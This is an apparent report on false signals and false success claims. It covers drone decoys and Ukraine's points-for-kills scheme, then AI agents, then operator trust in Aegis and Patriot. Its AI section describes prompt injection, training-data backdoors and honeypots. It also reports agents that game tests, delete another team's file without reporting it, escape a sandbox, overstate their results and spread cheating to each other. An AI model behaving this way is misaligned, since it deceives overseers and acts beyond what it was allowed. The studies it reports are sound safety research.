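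A single transmitter can divert several drones without using an interceptor on each. But a diverted drone still comes down somewhere with its warhead, and false signals can reach friendly drones and civil aircraft.

Ukrinform lists resistance to electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, among the main aims of Russia's changes to the Shahed. The changes suggest that Ukrainian interference had some effect, but they don't show how many drones went off course or whether jamming or spoofing was responsible.

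### How long a decoy works

A decoy works until the enemy can tell it from a real target in time to act on the difference. A dummy launcher may work only until a drone flies close enough for its operator to see what the launcher is made of. Operators can also draw a rule of thumb from Falin's explanation, which is to search the area around an unusually visible launcher before attacking it. Russian troops could respond by hiding their dummies better or leaving a real launcher in view.

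The Gerbera has lasted much longer. Russia was still using it about two years after it first appeared, even though Ukraine had recovered many and knew how they worked. That knowledge doesn't change the decoy's radar echo. An interceptor's camera may show that a drone is a decoy, but only after the defender has launched the interceptor.

Software may learn from examples to recognize a decoy. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, reports that Ukraine's Avengers Labs has about five million labeled battlefield images for training target recognition models. The Avengers detection system analyzes more than 100,000 video streams a month. Britain and Denmark have access to the training platform.

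Suppose a model flags 90 of 100 real launchers and 120 of 200 dummies, for a precision of 43%. If retraining cuts the number of flagged dummies to 20, precision rises to 82%. But if the new model also rejects 20 launchers that the old one flagged, 20 more launchers go undetected. The enemy could encourage this mistake by making real launchers look like known dummies.

Retraining also requires correct labels. If everyone who watched a video mistook the dummy for a launcher, the footage would enter the training data labeled as a launcher, and the model would learn the same mistake.

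It is less clear how decoys affect armed drones that recognize targets automatically. Miller's article warns that AI systems could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, but this is not a test result. Modern War Institute argues that armies should buy "good enough" decoys of medium quality in larger numbers, partly because of automatic recognition.

Maurin is the most explicit about the limits of the evidence. He saw people react to the call at Kotlyne, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as his proposal, "not an observed result". He expects a new false signature to work best when the enemy first encounters it, before a system has trained on confirmed examples. He adds that even a decoy the system eventually rejects may take up computing capacity or an analyst's time. He calls both ideas hypotheses, although his company would benefit if they were true.

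Trials could settle the question by showing the same drones real vehicles and decoys, counting the attacks on each, and repeating the test after retraining. The results would show how quickly a decoy design becomes less effective. Maurin gives no figure for this.

### Points for hits on video

Ukraine's government launched the Army of Drones Bonus program in August 2024. Units upload videos of their strikes to DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and receive "ePoints" for each hit that reviewers accept. They spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online store called Brave1 Market. By mid-2025, more than 420 drone units had joined.

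The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026) says the point values are classified, but officials and soldiers have disclosed many of them. The table shows values from *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025). The last column converts the larger award into basic attack drones at their June 2025 price of 1.3 points.

| Target | Wounded or damaged | Killed or destroyed | Basic drones this buys |
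|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Drone pilot | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| Tank | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Rocket launcher | Not given | Up to 70 | 53 |

A unit that uses a drone to capture a soldier alive earns 120 points, enough for 92 basic drones.

The government changes these values to redirect the units. Killing an infantryman earned two points at first, then six from October 2024 and later 12, as Russia came to rely on small groups of men on foot. Barker dates the last increase to May 2025, while Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* dates it to September. On December 4, 2026, the Defense Ministry announced that short-range air-defense units would earn five times as many points for downing a jet drone as for downing an ordinary Shahed (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

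Units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment through the store in its first year. The Defense Ministry also publishes rankings of units by points, so points can earn a commander prestige as well as drones.

### How Ukraine checks the claims

To count, a strike generally needs two videos, one from the attack drone as it approaches, which usually cuts out on impact, and one from a reconnaissance drone showing the result. Analysts in Kyiv check the time stamps and decide whether the target was hit or destroyed. This is far stricter than the truck count in Laos, where crews' reports were enough.

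The system has still accepted false claims. In *Destruction rating*, the journalist Yurii Butusov investigated a brigade that reported the most destroyed targets in its area in December 2024, ahead of some of Ukraine's best-known drone units. Neighboring units doubted the figures. Butusov found that the database had counted one dead soldier several times and listed an undamaged armored vehicle as destroyed. It also recorded two four-man assault groups as killed, although the video showed otherwise.

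The brigade lost 300 points after a review. Butusov blamed weak checking in the brigade and confusion in Kyiv over who was in charge of the verification team. The team then tightened its controls and let neighboring units see each other's reports. Neighboring units are good at checking claims because they know the ground and compete for the same drones, but that competition also gives them a reason to dispute honest claims.

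In an interview published in May 2026, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said some units were still having hits rejected, with reviewers turning down 40% of those they submitted in April. According to dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*, he had placed auditors in command posts to check videos before units sent them in. The auditors can order a pilot to fly back for more evidence.

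The 40% applies only to some units, and a rejected claim may still be true. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), a pilot, Denys N., said his crew had hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three vehicles, but that crews often lack one of the two videos. The attack drone's picture may fail early, or the second drone may be busy directing artillery.

Brovdi also said that about 20% of hits can't be confirmed, for example when a building collapses on the soldiers inside. Suppose a unit submits 100 hits and reviewers accept 60, all of them real. If those 60 are 80% of the unit's real hits, the true number is 60 / 0.80 = 75, which is lower than the unit's claim but higher than the official count.

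Video has other weaknesses as evidence. Footage of a drone hitting a convincing dummy seems to confirm a claimed kill, as cockpit video could in Kosovo, unless the second drone shows wood or rubber in the wreckage. Units can also stage footage. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia stages fake frontline videos to exaggerate battlefield gains* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Ukrainian military spokesman accused a Russian unit of sending its commanders videos of captured ground that it had filmed far behind the front. This is one army's accusation against another, but any headquarters that relies on video could be deceived in this way.

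The reviewers are independent of the crews but not of the government that publishes the totals. Britain's defense chief, Richard Knighton, watched the process on a visit to Ukraine. He said that staff assessed each attack before adding it to the running total, which rose by eight in the two hours he was there, according to *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'*. He could not tell from watching whether their decisions were right.

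### What the points encourage

When killing infantrymen earned few points, some drone crews chased armored vehicles while Russian soldiers on foot came dangerously close to Ukrainian positions. Shevko reports that some units also kept intelligence from their neighbors, and others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones. A quiet sector may then have too few drones when an attack comes.

Units also compete over the same target. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (July 2025), a soldier named Dymytro said that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. If one unit earned 20 points for damaging a tank and another earned 40 for finishing it off, the tank would have produced 60 points. The second strike can be useful, since the Russians may be able to tow away and repair a damaged tank, but the points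 give the second unit a reason to attack it even when a better target is nearby.

Crews can neglect targets that earn no points. A pilot told Barker that his team burned a log raft behind an armored vehicle that another team had already hit, and received no points for it. The raft could have carried Russian vehicles across a river. The army officer Oleksandr Karpiuk complained in 2025 that crews no longer had an incentive to find the air-defense systems that shoot down Ukraine's most expensive drones.

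The rules also favor units that are already well equipped. A unit needs drones to earn points, including a second drone to film the result, so new units struggle to catch up. Some that earned equipment waited months for it. One company commander said in June 2025 that hers had been waiting since January.

A reader's comment on *The Ukraine War and the Kill Market* points out the basic problem with the scheme, which is that it rewards videos of kills rather than the kills themselves. A target could escape while a crew waits for a second drone to film the attack. The comment gives no example of this happening, but pilots told Shevko that they put enormous effort into proving their hits, which takes time from other missions.

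### The case for the scheme

Supporters answer that Ukraine has too few drones and needs to send them to the crews who use them best. The scheme lets headquarters set priorities while units choose the equipment that suits them. A soldier from the 22nd Mechanized Brigade told the BBC that his exhausted comrades found it a decent motivation. In many units, the scheme supplies only about 20% of the drones, so units in quiet sectors don't have to depend on points.

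Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames the withheld intelligence on a minority of selfish commanders. He told Shevko about a joint operation in which his regiment and another unit destroyed three vehicles. They disagreed over one of them because each commander insisted that the other take the credit. Fedorenko's regiment ranked sixth in September 2025, so it was doing well under the scheme.

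The government's willingness to change the point values is a stronger defense, because officials can correct a bad incentive within months if somebody notices it. Karpiuk had also objected that a skilled Russian drone operator was worth only 3.2 points. By October 2025, killing one earned 25 points, and in April 2026 the ministry made it worth twice as much as killing an infantryman. War on the Rocks reports that units now earn more for evacuating wounded comrades than for killing enemies.

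New values don't make the count more accurate, though, and higher rewards may encourage more doubtful claims. In September 2025, Digital State UA reported over 18,000 Russian soldiers "eliminated", twice as many as in October 2024. The Independent described the same 18,000 as killed or wounded. The higher reward may have contributed to the increase, but many more units had also joined the scheme.

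The same caution applies to the total for all targets, which rose from about 105,800 hits in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. A hit means the drone struck its target, not necessarily that it destroyed it. The ministry also added new kinds of targets to the points list during the year, so crews had more reason to film and report strikes they might once have ignored.

Brovdi said in May that the average strike crew had about three confirmed hits a month, and set a goal of ten, called "Standard 10" (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*). Goodhart's law would predict that crews trying to reach ten will pick more easy targets and submit more weak claims. Brovdi's auditors can reject the weak claims, but hits on easy targets still count.

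Even a perfect count of Russian casualties would measure only part of what Ukraine needs, which is for Russia to lose soldiers faster than it can replace them. In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that about 50,000 Russian losses a month would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. Officials reported that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organization that analyzes the war, told the Washington Post that Ukraine's figures don't separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight.

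Analysts quoted by the newspaper thought Russia was probably losing more soldiers than it recruited, but one of them, Franz-Stefan Gady, said it would not run out of manpower. Michael Kofman, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said killing infantry would not be enough to win. He thought Ukraine also had to regain its advantage in drones, coordinate its units better and strike farther behind the front.

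## False data and false success reports in AI agents, 2023–2026

An AI agent carries out most of the sense-and-decide chain in a single program. It is built around a language model, which is trained to continue the text it is given. The agent's software gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model reads all the text again before writing its next request, and the cycle continues until it writes a final report.

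Web pages, documents and tool results serve as an AI agent's sensor readings, and the agent acts by making requests. Its final report often also serves as the damage assessment. Ukrainian drone crews need video from a second drone to prove a hit, but an agent usually describes its own results.

### Planted instructions

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as instructions embedded in content that an agent retrieves. An outsider who can edit a web page or send an email can plant text that looks like an instruction, and the agent may act on it with the user's permissions. This can come close to giving the agent an order, whereas a false radar echo can deceive an operator but can't give orders. The attack is possible because the user's instructions and the retrieved content reach the model in the same stream of text, and the model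 has to infer which parts to follow.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around the developer's rules. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, whose agent may leak private data, delete files or send unauthorized emails.

The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defenses against one of the two types of attack. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests generally used a fixed list of old attacks or automated methods not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defense and used programs to search for versions that worked. Against most of the defenses, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded.

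Two of the defenses are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside material. On a standard set of agent tasks, the old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adapted ones more than 95%. Emphasizing the user's task doesn't help much if the planted text appears to be part of it. In a contest to defeat the defenses, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

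The repaired Go programs likewise withstood the old attack but lost to a new one. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested each defense alone, to learn whether it could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their percentages therefore don't predict how often a single planted text would work against an agent with several layers of protection.

An attacker can often try more than once, though. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a contest from November in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, then:

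chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can plant text on many pages, or write to many agents, may be able to make that many attempts with little effort.

### Hidden triggers in training data

Data poisoning interferes with a model during training. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor.

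Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

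The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The table shows the small share of training tokens (words or pieces of words) that came from those 250 documents. It covers the standard runs, which used about 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
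| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn a pattern. The two effects seem to have roughly canceled out.

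The result has limits. Gibberish is a simple, easily noticed behavior, and leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents would have to get past the developer's filters, and someone would later have to include the trigger in the model's input. Further training may also weaken a backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training on clean text gradually reduced the effect.

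Souly and colleagues also tested a more dangerous backdoor by giving the model Llama 3.1 8B additional training so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But an attacker would have to reach the smaller datasets that companies use for this later stage, often with help from outside contractors, and the team notes that there is less research on how feasible this is.

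### Decoy computers

Defenders can also feed false data to an agent through a honeypot, a decoy computer or service that imitates a real one to attract and observe attackers. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested whether automated attackers could recognize honeypots on an isolated network. Some imitated a remote login service, and the others imitated industrial control equipment.

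The researchers compared two groups of agents that used the same models, tools and networks. One group's prompts also included known signs of a honeypot and a rule for classifying them. Over twelve rounds, each group encountered 1,008 decoy services.

| Model | Recognized without decoy knowledge | Recognized with decoy knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16% | 100% |
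| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26% | 91% |
| All three | 19% | 97% |

The signs appeared about equally often in both groups, so the unaware agents mostly failed to interpret evidence they already had. The agents recognized 68% of the login decoys but only 11% of the industrial ones. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen more about common internet services in training. Gemma recognized every login decoy without help and none of the industrial ones.

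Aware agents would probably do worse than 97% elsewhere. The test networks contained no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial service a decoy would have scored 100% on them. The aware agents mistook a real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time, but that figure comes from a single login service. The agents also had a list of signs that fit these decoys. Defenders can change those signs, and the experiment doesn't show how the agents would cope with decoys whose signs aren't on the list.

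Cordeiro and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 130 professional security testers. Those who knew there might be decoys made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify them. A general warning may therefore help the defender by making attackers hesitate, while a specific list of the signs of a decoy helps the attacker.

Decoys can also stop an agent without convincing it of anything. PentestGPT, an existing attack program with no knowledge of decoys, reached a verdict on only 38% of the 1,008 decoys. It got stuck on another 511 and, in the remaining 115 cases, reported findings about services it had never contacted.

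### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also falsely report success when no one is trying to deceive it. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is a proxy for the work the developer wants.

Suppose an agent must repair a program that will be scored on ten tests. It can try to find and fix the fault, or it can write code that only returns the ten expected answers. A successful repair and the stored answers both earn full marks. If an honest repair succeeds 40% of the time and the stored answers always pass, the shortcut earns 2.5 times as much reward on average, so training will favor it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it requires no intent to mislead. Researchers call it reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable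 Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. They also call it cheating, which here describes the agent's behavior and doesn't imply a motive.

The scorer may also reward cheating in tests run after training. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 hacking exercises. To pass an exercise, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of text that it was supposed to obtain by breaking into a practice system. A correct flag proves that the agent broke in only if there is no easier way to get it. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the files that ran the test.

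The company audited every run:

pass rate = solved legitimately + passed by cheating

41.5% = 26.1% + 15.4%

Cheating accounted for 37% of the passes, and for some models the pass rate was up to five times the legitimate rate. The legitimate rate of 26.1% could understate what the models can do, since an agent that found a shortcut might have solved the exercise without it. The pass rate alone couldn't show which agents were able to do that.

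Adding a detailed list of forbidden behavior and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the company's measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more with the added instructions. The models also shifted from searching the web to probing the test equipment.

Cheating is also difficult to detect. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to review the complete record of each test and treats its counts as lower bounds, because the reviewer may miss cases. All five models the institute tested had cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers later asked about the cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for the record.

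Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks as a kind of decoy, so that software, rather than a reviewer, can detect when an agent exploits one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents exploit those loopholes, but an agent could still cheat in a way he hadn't planned for.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each model, it calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another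 team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
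| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The sample is small. If each scenario ran five times, there were 125 runs per model, and 0.8% is one run with cheating. Even if the runs are independent, the 95% interval for one case in 125 is almost zero to about 4.4%. Gray Swan reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Chance could explain the gap between the top OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the gap between them and the bottom two models.

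These rates aren't comparable with Dreadnode's 37%, which is a share of passes rather than of all runs and comes from hacking exercises with different models. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

A model can resist planted instructions but still cheat, or the reverse. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection but cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. An agent's success reports can therefore be unreliable even when it is better protected against outsiders.

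Cheating can also do damage outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Overstated research results

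An agent may do real work and then exaggerate the result. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training AI models, and compared their methods with one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated their results.

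Anyone who read only the write-ups would have overrated the methods. Epoch AI could correct that impression because it had an independent standard, the measured improvement from the human method. The test covered one research problem, so it doesn't show how often agents exaggerate in other work.

High scores can mislead even if nobody cheats or exaggerates. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that led its index of benchmark results. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The index may accurately measure what it covers and still be a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job.

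### How far the comparison with kill claims goes

The closest wartime parallel to reward hacking is the rule by which gunship crews in Laos counted a direct hit as a destroyed truck even if nothing burned. The Air Force's stricter rule cut the 1970–71 total of destroyed trucks by about a third, and Dreadnode's audit cut the agents' average success rate by 37%. The similar size of the two reductions is a coincidence, but both corrections replaced an easy criterion with one closer to the real goal. In both cases, the people reading the totals had relied on evidence supplied by the crew or agent they were judging.

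But the crews often couldn't see what they had hit, and many of their false claims were honest mistakes. An agent that copies a published answer leaves a record of where it found the answer, and an agent that exaggerates an experiment usually has the measurements in its own files. These false reports are harder to explain as honest mistakes because the agent's own records contradict them.

Auditors also have a much easier job. The enemy can remove a wreck, but the record of an agent's run stays available unless someone deletes it. A random sample of runs therefore needs no correction for missing evidence, although it still needs a reviewer who can recognize cheating. Testers can also restore the starting conditions, repeat the task, and keep some of the tests secret.

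Agents may make more uniform errors than aircrews did. Units in Laos used different rules for counting a kill, but thousands of agents may run on the same model and share its weaknesses, so adding more of them doesn't provide an independent check.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's submission. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

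Among agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The instructions may have raised these rates, because agents could take the promise to accept any work that passed the tests as permission to cheat. Crews could likewise infer that false truck claims are allowed if their headquarters accepts every claim that meets its criteria.

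## How operators come to trust a misled system, 1988–2026

Armed forces usually keep a person between a machine's recommendation and the weapon, partly so that someone can catch the machine's mistakes. This works only if the person has time to check, has evidence from another source, can see on the display what is uncertain, and feels free to refuse. The target assessment officers in Thailand rarely got such outside evidence, and operators of faster systems have also had to decide within about a minute.

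In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. Either error can lead a crew to kill people by mistake. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner after misreading largely correct data, and in 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after accepting a computer's wrong classification.

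### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines long-range radar, data displays and missile control. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data.

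The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles.

| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the captain heard |
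|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A steady civilian code, and one brief military code | The code of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Altitude | Climbing to 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly |
| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide | Turning off its route to attack |

A transponder is a radio device that answers an electronic query with a code. The ship's equipment queried transponders in a fixed area, which the operator had to move by hand and had left on the airport. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the operator matched a signal from a military plane on the ground to the airliner taking off. A sailor then checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the route crossed a time zone and the airliner was late.

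The altitude error is harder to explain. An operator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which a person who expects an attack misreads the data to fit that expectation. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. The captain's air-defense adviser had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he relied on colleagues he trusted.

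The displays made the error harder to catch. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. He had also moved his best air-defense officer to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took over that man's usual post, which removed a check on the reports.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who led U.S. Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Crist's view fits the captain's behavior better. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an attacker. He might have waited again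 if he had known that the aircraft was climbing.

Nothing in the investigation's account suggests that Iran was trying to deceive the ship that day. But Crowe argued that the civilian code could not have cleared the aircraft, because an attacker might send one to hide its identity. By that reasoning, even a genuine code was almost no evidence that an aircraft was civilian.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes case as an example of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. The investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft and that people still had to make that judgment. The crew had the right data, but Aegis had not given them an identification to reject.

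### Blame for waiting

In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another American warship, the Stark. Afterward, the Navy told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. Crews were also under standing guidance to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A captain could therefore cite the rules if he fired too early, but he risked his crew and his career if he waited too long.

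The reviewers endorsed Rogers's decision to fire, given the information he had. The defense secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, according to another release of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Crowe's argument for leniency is reasonable, since no captain can check every report in a battle. But if mistaken shots are treated leniently while crews have a strict duty to defend the ship, the next crew has more reason to fire than to wait.

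### Patriot and the friendly aircraft of 2003

The Patriot air-defense system made the opposite kind of mistake during the invasion of Iraq. Its computer misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crews believed it and shot them down. On March 22, 2003, this killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. The pilot of the other aircraft, a U.S. Navy F/A-18, also died.

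The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a series of failures in the British case. The Tornado's transponder was not working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. As the aircraft descended toward its base, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

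The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not answer their query. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler transponder check that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The crew therefore had almost no evidence from outside their own system.

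American investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British inquiry also blamed the computer's criteria and the crew's training. The British explanation is better because a transponder failure is foreseeable and should not be enough to get an aircraft classified as a missile.

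The F/A-18 case differed in that the computer misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. It also described a case in which an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery that they had mistaken for an enemy one.

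### Why a rare error became likely

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft:

precision = 9 / (9 + 2) = 82%

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights:

friendly aircraft shot down per flight = 2 / 41,000 = about 1 in 20,000

The system and its crews were therefore right about friendly aircraft on more than 99.99% of flights, but 18% of their targets were friendly. There were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate made friendly aircraft a large share of the targets. A crew member who had watched the system handle thousands of tracks correctly had good reason to trust it, but most of those tracks were aircraft it had not recommended engaging.

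The Army had received warnings from operational tests that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft, according to Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and crew training did not cover it. Crews practiced set drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

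Hawley traces some of this confidence to Patriot's "seeming success" against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. If he is right, crews in the next war believed the software partly because of an uncertain record in the previous one. He also warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do.

In 1988 people made most of the errors, and more trust in the instruments might have saved Flight 655. The machine made the initial error in 2003, when less trust might have saved the Tornado. A general instruction to trust machines more or less would therefore not have helped in both cases. Each crew needed a quick way to check a conclusion against separate evidence.

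### Experiments on trust

Experiments can measure misplaced trust directly because the researchers know the right answer to every question. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reported the best-known military example, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

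People were most likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew a lot. The latter group was very small, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Each participant did five practice rounds and then ten trials, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. The table covers the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

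| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages in the second row understate the danger, because only about half of the advice was wrong. When it was wrong, about 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets followed it. Kahn and colleagues obtained roughly the same figures after adjusting for differences in age, sex and other characteristics.

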